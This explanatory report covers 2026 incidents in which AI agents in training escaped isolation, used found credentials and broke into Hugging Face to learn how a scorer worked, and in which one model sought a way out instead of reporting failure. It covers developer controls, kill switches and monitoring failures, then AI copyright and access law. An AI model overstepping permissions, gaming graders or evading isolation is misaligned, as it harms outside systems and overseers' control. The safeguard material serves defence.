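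Impossible tasks seem to have made the problem worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the July evaluation, yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up. Most already had the answer they needed, but they had read online that the test also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't, so breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing. METR likewise concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to work out how the scorer operated. Some agents refused to take part and called the activity unethical in their written reasoning.

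These causes can combine. On 20 September, a configuration error made the internet reachable, but the model also looked for a way out instead of reporting that its search had failed. A company that blames such an incident on the error alone makes the problem sound easier to solve than it is.

Outsiders have checked some of this. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour in July, and the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its account. The UK institute and Irregular discovered their own incidents, though the details given here come from OpenAI. The hundredfold reduction, the monitoring replay and the trend during training are OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI's explanation of the September run and Anthropic's report of 9 October also rest on the developers' word alone.

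### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation and continuous monitoring of training runs that use tools. Monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to run it. OpenAI also began using more graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

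Anthropic announced a cut in live access before OpenAI did, and its cut applies to internal evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic started restricting its newest models two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy.

OpenAI made that announcement on 23 October. Its most advanced models now train on a cached web, where they still have browsers, code environments and tools for operating a computer. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some evaluation may still use it.

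The safety of a cached web depends on how well it is isolated from the live internet. *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says the September model found a way out of this "offline world", so the cached web was already in use then. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models until 1 October. According to Business Standard, some outside connections remain because researchers need them for measurements, logging and authentication. OpenAI's own tests of the isolation still found gaps, which the company says it has repaired.

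OpenAI will keep the policy until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", as Engadget quotes the company, but it hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve. If OpenAI restores access, outsiders therefore won't be able to judge whether it has met its own condition.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains how the company's protections change as a model moves from research to release. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage. The table combines this with details from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

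| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The cached web, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | The wider internet, workplace messages, code and internal systems | Alignment, controls in the surrounding software, and monitoring |
| Release | The live web, and any accounts the customer connects | Alignment and controls in the surrounding software |

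Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend and to respond to human oversight. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and that the July attack showed why isolation alone isn't enough either.

### Why released models keep live access

Under this plan, a model gets more access as it moves towards customers, who far outnumber OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's main reason is that it knows less about a model's behaviour during training than after months of testing. Diario TI adds that research models may be only partly aligned and that researchers deliberately put them in adverse conditions.

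The case for isolating a model from the internet is also stronger during training than after release, however well the model behaves. Training changes the weights, so a model that earns a reward by breaking a rule becomes more likely to break it again. A released model's weights are fixed, so one bad run doesn't make the next more likely. A model in training can also learn to search and browse from stored pages, but a customer who wants a released model to book a train needs it to use the real site.

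The first objection is that safeguards can make incidents much rarer and still leave as many in total if customers run far more tasks. Suppose safeguards cut the rate at which a model oversteps its permissions from one run in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the same hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured. A developer would then expect 100 incidents in 100,000 training runs without safeguards, and another 100 in ten million customer tasks with full safeguards. OpenAI measured the reduction using ChatGPT's own software and instructions, so a company that builds its own agent on the same model may not get the same protection.

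Offline training can also delay the discovery of problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who used a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. If a model is first connected to the live web after training, some of its faults may appear only then. This supports a period of closely monitored internal use before release, which OpenAI's plan includes. However, staff then face the risk themselves, because their messages and code are connected to the model.

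Some critics want OpenAI to go further and disconnect its training systems from the internet. According to InfoCom, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He questioned whether the gain in safety would justify that burden for a company that did it alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said in September that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, which need many different tools and resources.

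Adler's point is about physical separation, so it isn't an argument against a cached web, which lets researchers stay where they are. It does explain why some connections remain. The restriction would also put a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors accepted it too.

Erik Vaughan, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, gives these difficulties less weight. In Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, he points out that the isolation in July was a software setting on a shared cloud computer, not a physical disconnection. He regards limiting a model's reach as engineering with known methods, and making models trustworthy as research with no deadline. But he would physically disconnect only systems whose takeover could endanger many lives, such as power grids and water supplies. This protects the most important targets from every attacker, including models from other developers, but it would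 not have protected Hugging Face, whose business depends on being online.

The developers' reasons justify stricter isolation in training but not live access for every released model, because the risk after release depends mostly on what a customer connects and which safeguards stay on. Some customers can avoid the live web without giving up search. OpenAI offers its cached web in eligible ChatGPT workspaces, and according to its help page, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, cached access is the default in a configuration for regulated workspaces. If the cache lacks a page, OpenAI suggests that users supply the material themselves.

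### Limits an ordinary operator can set

An organization that connects an agent to its own systems can limit what the agent can do, even though it can't change how the developer trained the model. Suppose the Ostley council uses an agent to handle emailed applications for parking permits.

The council should start with least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. The agent has to check whether an applicant lives at the stated address, and the council's software can return a yes or no without giving the agent access to the whole register. OpenAI's August measures include reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active when no task needs them. Similarly, the council can let the agent issue a permit only while an application is open.

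A list of approved destinations should cover everything the agent's machine can contact, including background services. In both July and September, OpenAI's models got out through a supporting service, which a rule that applied only to the browser would not have covered. After September, OpenAI limited the service involved to approved destinations and added blocks in two independent layers.

The agent also needs clear instructions, even though they can't enforce the limits. The council should tell it what each site is for and what to do when an application can't go ahead. If the agent can pass a difficult case to a clerk, it may be less likely to look for a way around the obstacle. For tests, the council should use invented website names ending in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve for such uses so that they can't belong to anyone. Such a name would probably have prevented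 the mix-up in Irregular's exercise.

The agent should have its own account, with credentials that no employee or other agent uses. The council can then tell from the records who did what, and can lock out the agent without locking out its staff. Credentials that expire quickly do less damage if they leak. At Hugging Face and in the UK institute's tests, agents used credentials they had found in public view.

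The software around the agent should hold irreversible actions, such as deleting records or emailing an outsider, until a person approves them. The agent can issue an ordinary permit without approval, because the council can cancel it the next day. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions keeps requests few enough for staff to read each one.

Logs should record every request the agent makes and every reply it receives. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September, which recommend storage that lets software add entries but never change them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but any operator investigating an incident needs a log that the agent can't edit. The council will also need such a log to meet its legal duties to report incidents.

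Finally, the council needs an automatic way to stop the agent. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI admitted the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A month earlier, the company had told its teams to pause activity after the most serious alerts unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, but people may hesitate to step in when they expect software to do it.

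In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job gets an identifier, which the software running the model checks before it generates any output. Once a person or a monitoring system has stopped a job, the software rejects further requests from it, whatever the job's own code does. If Control Room fails, the software rejects all requests. OpenAI says a stop takes effect within 35 seconds, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company hasn't published independent test results or figures on false alarms.

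The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system triggers the job's shutdown. Suppose an agent takes one action every five seconds and an alert arrives 15 minutes after its first forbidden action.

| How the run stops | Time since the first forbidden action | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, two and a half hours after the alert | 165 minutes | 1,980 |
| By hand, 30 minutes after the alert | 45 minutes | 540 |
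| Automatically, 35 seconds after the alert | 15 minutes 35 seconds | 187 |

Even with the automatic stop, the agent has time for 187 actions, nearly all of them before the alert. The council can shorten that time with fixed limits that don't depend on detecting bad intentions. For example, its software could end a run after 50 requests or at the first attempt to contact an unapproved destination. The stop should block the agent's tool calls and cancel its credentials, in case part of the program keeps running.

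With parking permits, a false alarm takes a clerk a few minutes to deal with, but stopping an agent halfway through moving records between two databases could leave errors in both. The operator of such an agent has to decide in advance how to stop it safely, and should test the procedure while a job is running.

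## Meeting the legal duties on data and on access

A crawler copied the Ostley newspaper's election report from the paper's site, the developer stored it, training software copied it again, and the model may later repeat parts of it to a user. Copyright law applies to each of these acts separately, so a court can allow one and forbid another. Copyright protects the report's wording but not its facts, so anyone may state that Joan Pettit is mayor. Other laws cover personal data in the corpus, and still others apply once a model can enter someone else's computer.

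### Copying for training

In the United States, developers mostly rely on fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors to decide whether it applies: why someone copied the work, what kind of work it is, how much of it they copied, and how the copying affects the work's market.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied these factors to Anthropic in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Three authors had brought the case, Bartz v. Anthropic. Anthropic had made a working copy of each book it selected for training, a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers, and a tokenized copy. The authors claimed that the finished model held a fourth, compressed copy, and Alsup accepted this for the sake of argument.

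Alsup still found the training to be fair use, because its purpose was very different from that of reading the books and a model needs so much text that using any one book was reasonable. Software also filtered Claude's output before it reached the public, so the authors didn't claim that users had received infringing text. Alsup added that they could bring a different case if such text ever reached users. Researchers have since extracted most of a Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though only by bypassing its safeguards.

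Alsup compared training to the way people read books, remember them and then write their own. Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that kind of comparison because a person who learns from books can't produce millions of competing works. Meta still won because, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), a machine-written summary of court papers, the thirteen authors offered no meaningful evidence that its models would flood the market for their books. Chhabria limited his ruling to those authors and wrote that companies will generally need to pay for copying works to train their models.

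The disagreement matters because a filter that stops a model from repeating a novel can't stop it from writing a competing one. If other judges follow Chhabria, the outcome will depend on sales evidence, which may differ between romance novels, news reports and textbooks.

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer, in a case about a legal search tool rather than a chatbot. ROSS, a start-up, trained the tool on memos built from thousands of headnotes, the short summaries that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its Westlaw service. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains that ROSS could have copied the court opinions themselves, which are free, but found the headnotes easier to use. The tool did the same job as Westlaw, which ROSS admitted it wanted to replace.

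In that September 2026 ruling, the Third Circuit also counted the income that Thomson Reuters could have earned by licensing headnotes as training data. Chhabria had refused to count such income, and counting it is somewhat circular, since developers pay for licences only if they think they need them. The Third Circuit distinguished ROSS's tool from models that generate new text. Even so, a company that trains a model on a competitor's database to sell a substitute for it is in a position much closer to ROSS's than to Anthropic's.

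### Keeping pirated copies

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup found the scanning fair because each digital copy replaced a printed one that Anthropic had paid for. He refused to excuse the pirated books. Anthropic had kept them in a permanent library, even those it had decided not to train on, and he treated building that library as a use separate from training.

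He also doubted that piracy could be excused even if a developer trained on the files immediately and then deleted them, but he didn't need to decide the point. Chhabria was more lenient and judged Meta's downloads by their purpose, which was training. A developer can't safely rely on either view until an appeals court chooses between them.

Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts for wilful infringement, so damages for 482,000 books could range from about $360 million to $72 billion. The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) mentions possible damages in the hundreds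 of billions, which would require many more books than the settlement covers.

The judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and overruled objections that the sum was too small. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). The settlement releases Anthropic only from claims about conduct up to 25 August 2025 and doesn't cover what its models write. Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing separately. Anthropic paid the $1.5 billion because of how it acquired the books, and it would have avoided that cost by buying them. People often describe the sum as the price of training on books, but Anthropic had already won on training.

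### Whether the weights contain a copy

A German court has taken a stricter view of memorized text. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine German songs, and the Regional Court of Munich largely upheld its claims on 11 November 2025. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that prompts as simple as asking for the lyrics of a named song had produced long, nearly exact passages.

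The court concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the weights and that this was itself a reproduction, even though the model stores them only as probabilities. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains that the judges limited this exception to copies made for temporary analysis, which excludes lasting copies in a model. They held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the infringing answers.

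OpenAI has appealed. It argues that models learn statistical patterns and don't store copies that anyone can retrieve, as Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reported in April. This is right for most of a corpus, because the weights are far too small to hold it. The argument is much less convincing for the lyrics of a hit song, which appear on thousands of pages and which the model produced on request. Even if the judgment is upheld, it wouldn't mean that a model contains a copy of every page it trained on, and a rights holder would have to show that the model can output the particular text.

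In July 2026, the same Munich court ruled against Suno, a company that sells AI-generated music. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly, and found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. An English court had taken the opposite view of model weights in a case brought by the picture agency Getty, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). An output filter helped Anthropic in California, but under the Munich reasoning the copy in the weights infringes whether or not anyone sees it, so a developer that offers one model in several countries can't rely on a filter everywhere.

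### The New York Times case

The largest pending American case combines 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including the one The New York Times filed in December 2023. OpenAI asked the court on 4 September 2026 to rule, without a trial, that pretraining on news articles is fair use. The US government supports OpenAI and Microsoft, and told the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability (Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The news organizations replied that the companies want to be able to copy whole articles freely (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

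The publishers claim 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. If the court agreed, the statutory minimum of $750 per article would come to $8.1 billion.

On 30 October, OpenAI published extracts from 20 briefs supporting its side. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, notes that OpenAI quoted none of the briefs supporting the publishers and didn't say how many there were. It also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and sides with neither party. Wikimedia accepts that training was probably fair but thinks fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

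The Wikimedia Foundation's *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026) argues that if training required a licence, only the richest companies could afford to build models, and volunteers would lose open-source tools. It also argues that publishers would put more of their work behind barriers if developers could ignore licences altogether, so Wikipedia's editors would have fewer sources to cite.

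The judge, Sidney Stein, had not ruled by 5 November. Publishers won a smaller point elsewhere on 4 December, when an appeals court revived two other media companies' claims that OpenAI removed copyright information from their articles before training on them (Weld, 2026, *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*).

### What an opt-out can express

A site owner who doesn't want to sue can ask crawlers to stay away. The usual method is robots.txt, a text file that dates from 1994. The Ostley newspaper could write:

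`User-agent: GPTBot`
`Disallow: /`

`User-agent: OAI-SearchBot`
`Allow: /`

GPTBot collects text for OpenAI's training, and OAI-SearchBot collects it for search, so blocking only GPTBot would keep the newspaper in search results but out of future training sets. This works only because OpenAI uses separate names for the two. The file lists only crawlers and paths, so if a developer uses one crawler for everything, or launches a new one under another name, the newspaper has no line that allows search but refuses training.

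The file also doesn't cover copies on other sites or pages already in an archive. Only the site's owner can edit it, so a freelance photographer whose pictures appear in the newspaper can't change its rules. Nothing in the file enforces those rules, and the internet standard for robots.txt, published in 2022, states that they are not a form of access control.

Newer signals are meant to fill the gaps. In 2025, the web infrastructure company Cloudflare introduced a notation that lets a site state separately whether its content may be used for search, AI responses and AI training. A standards group is working on a common vocabulary for the same purpose. Really Simple Licensing, also introduced in 2025, adds licence terms and prices. Cloudflare can also charge crawlers for access. Its servers withhold the page and return a price, then deliver the page if the crawler's operator agrees to pay.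 This is much stronger than asking crawlers to comply, but it works only on crawlers that Cloudflare recognizes.

Opt-outs have the most legal force in the EU. A 2019 directive makes a copyright exception for text and data mining, but commercial developers can't rely on it if the owner has reserved the rights in a suitable way, such as a machine-readable notice. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. No US statute gives robots.txt the same legal effect.

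Sites have used the file heavily. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the sources of the C4 corpus and found that, within a year, new restrictions had closed off at least 5% of its tokens and at least 28% of those from its most important and best-maintained sources. Because well-maintained sites opt out more often, a developer who complies is left with worse data as well as less of it.

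Compliance with robots.txt is uneven. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) found in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* that crawlers obeyed stricter rules less often, and that some AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. TollBit, which sells AI developers access to publishers' pages, reported that the share of AI visits ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to 12.9% in early 2025. TollBit benefits from alarm about this, and part of the increase may come from software that fetches pages for individual users. Operators of such software often say that robots.txt doesn't apply to it.

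### Fetching a page for one user

Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, says its fetcher generally ignores robots.txt when a user has asked for a page, much as a person's browser would. Anthropic says its equivalent obeys the file. The argument for ignoring it is that the user could have opened the page without help. But a user who gets a full summary may never visit the page, where they would have seen the newspaper's advertisements and might have subscribed.

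The Rio Times reports that OpenAI defends Browse, ChatGPT's tool for reading live pages, as fair use. If it isn't fair use, OpenAI argues, sites that didn't opt out gave an implied licence. This second argument would make robots.txt matter far more in American law, and it would be hard on small publishers that have never heard of the file.

If the court accepts Wikimedia's distinction, a developer could train on the newspaper's report without paying but would need permission to reproduce most of it in an answer. The answer would be treated differently because it can replace the page, even though pretraining copies millions of pages and the answer copies one. An operator can lower this risk by quoting briefly and linking to the source. Switching to a cached web doesn't avoid it, because the cache is another copy.

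### Telling the public what went into the corpus

Copyright owners can't enforce an opt-out if they don't know who copied their work. The EU AI Act therefore requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets and the crawlers they used, and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

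California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 to generative AI systems that people in the state can use. Developers must provide a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, when they collected the data, and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. xAI challenged the law in court in December 2025, arguing among other things that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

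These duties help large publishers more than small ones. The Ostley newspaper's domain would almost certainly fall outside the top tenth, and a developer could truthfully write "publicly available web pages" in a Californian summary without mentioning the newspaper. Neither law requires a list of the pages a connected model consults for an answer, so an operator who wants such a list has to keep one.

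### Erasing a person from the weights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression, so Joan Pettit couldn't use it to remove the fact that she is mayor. A private person has a better claim to have an old address removed from the corpus.

The developer can delete the address from the corpus and from any document store, but removing it from the weights is harder. Regulators have disagreed about whether weights contain personal data at all. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store any. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, rejected that as a general rule. It said a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data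 out of it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Testing is needed to tell whether a model meets this standard, and the extraction experiments suggest that many models would fail for at least some people.

As with memorized text, developers usually filter the name out of responses and leave the page out of the next corpus, which hides the data without erasing it. Unlearning seems closer to what the law requires, but it often leaves the facts in the weights. Regulators can also take the harsher step of ordering a company to delete its models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the photo app Everalbum delete photographs and the models it had built from them. No regulator has imposed this on a leading language model, and doing so over one person's address would be grossly disproportionate.

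The law also requires data to be accurate. In 2025, a Norwegian man complained that ChatGPT had described him as the murderer of his children. There was no false record to delete, because the model had generated the story. The most dependable way to meet both duties is to keep records about people in a database, where someone can correct or remove them.

### Agents on other people's sites

Entering a computer system without permission may be illegal even if it causes no damage. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). To win damages under the provision at issue in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

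Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and that the company had ignored repeated requests to stop. An older case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, seemed to help Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held in that case that a platform can withdraw a company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. In March 2026, a district judge applied similar reasoning and barred the assistant from Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the judge's ruling "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents.

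On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works. Software on the user's computer sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions. The user's computer then contacts Amazon. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform.

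Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues because the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims.

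Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the result could differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose developer's servers contact the site directly. The second and third rows of the table apply that reasoning to arrangements the court didn't rule on.

| Arrangement | What contacts the site | Who probably "accesses" it |
|---|---|---|
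| Assistant in the user's own browser | The user's computer | The user |
| Browser on the developer's servers, working for a user | The developer's servers | Possibly the developer |
| Agent in a training run or test | The developer's or tester's servers | No user to point to, so the company, if anyone |

The distinction is fragile, because a user may not be able to tell the first two arrangements apart. It also moves some of the risk to the user, because a site could sue them for breaking its terms of service. The court left open claims in contract and tort. An operator such as the Ostley council should therefore check a site's terms before sending an agent there, even if the hacking statute allows the access.

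### When nobody asked for the intrusion

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires intentional access. Perplexity's users wanted the assistant to shop on Amazon, but nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face. A model isn't a person who can be charged or sued, and it is hard to attribute its choices to employees who didn't know about them. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar gap, since a prosecutor must show that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorized. The legal position changes if staff learn of an intrusion and let it continue.

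Negligence is a more natural claim. The victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss, so it matters whether the developer had earlier warnings. At OpenAI, a team had noticed unauthorized internet access more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But American courts often refuse damages for purely financial loss, and the main cost of a break-in may be staff time spent investigating it.

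California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the other elements of the claim. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and don't require proof of fault. Only individuals can claim compensation under them, so they wouldn't help a company in Hugging Face's position.

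Responsibility usually falls on whichever party, the developer or the operator, controlled the thing that went wrong. If the council gives its agent a staff password it doesn't need and the agent reads the wrong files, the council will struggle to blame the developer. The council has a better case if the agent gets past limits that the developer advertised as secure, though the contract may cap what the council can recover.

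Officials in Washington are also looking into the 2026 incidents. Reuters reported in September that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

### Rules for the developers of the largest models

None of the laws described so far specifies how developers should isolate a model. Newer rules cover dangerous capabilities and incidents, and apply indirectly to connected systems.

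| Rule | Who is bound | What triggers a duty | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with safety duties for the most powerful | Putting a model on the market, or a serious incident | Largely exempt, except testing in real-world conditions |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Releasing a model, or a critical safety incident | Partly covered, through duties on internal use |
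| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Nothing enforceable | Left to the companies' own controls |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, and a lawyer could argue that training on the live web counts as real-world testing. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise more, including an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

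SB 53 applies earlier in development, requiring large developers to send California regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's limit is 72 hours.

The definitions matter more than the deadlines. In California, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone may fall outside the definition.

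These rules also require reports to governments, but none requires the developer to tell the organization whose systems its model entered. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems itself. In the EU and the UK, an organization that suffers a personal data breach normally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, so the rule does not help while the breach goes unnoticed. The same deadline would apply to the Ostley council if its agent emailed a resident's records to a stranger, and the council would need its logs to work out whose records had been sent.

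The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but it has no legal force. Some signatories have asked for binding rules. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation that month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since published *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, which the blog thezvi describes as a five-part vision of what AI legislation should include.

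### Whether the law should limit live access

Two kinds of limit are under discussion, often together. One would restrict live internet access while developers train and test models. The other would let websites block finished agents that work for users.

Developers have supplied the main argument for the first. OpenAI cut live access in training because of the risk to outside systems, and that reason applies equally to its competitors. But its policy binds only OpenAI, which can reverse it whenever it judges its safeguards good enough. A law would protect outsiders from every developer it covers, and careful companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage to careless ones.

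President Trump opposes that approach and vowed in September never to "stifle" AI. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, has a more specific objection. He doubts that fully separating data centres from the internet is worth the burden for a company acting alone. A law that bound every company would address part of his objection, but companies would still bear the burden and face competition from countries without such a law. The law would also need a workable definition of isolation, because even OpenAI's cached web had gaps.

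Amazon argues for the second kind of limit, saying that agents in customers' accounts create security risks and that a site should be able to refuse them. Perplexity replies that people have a right to choose whatever AI they want. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity also suggests that Amazon has a commercial motive, since agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing.

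Perplexity's argument is strong for an agent that does what its user asked, but it doesn't apply to a training run, in which no customer has chosen anything. The July attack is therefore much better evidence for limits on training than for Amazon's position. For finished agents, requiring them to identify themselves would be milder than giving sites a right to exclude them. It would address Amazon's complaint about concealment and let sites trace an agent that misbehaves. But a site that can recognize agents can also block them, so Perplexity would have reason to resist even an identification rule unless the law also protected access.
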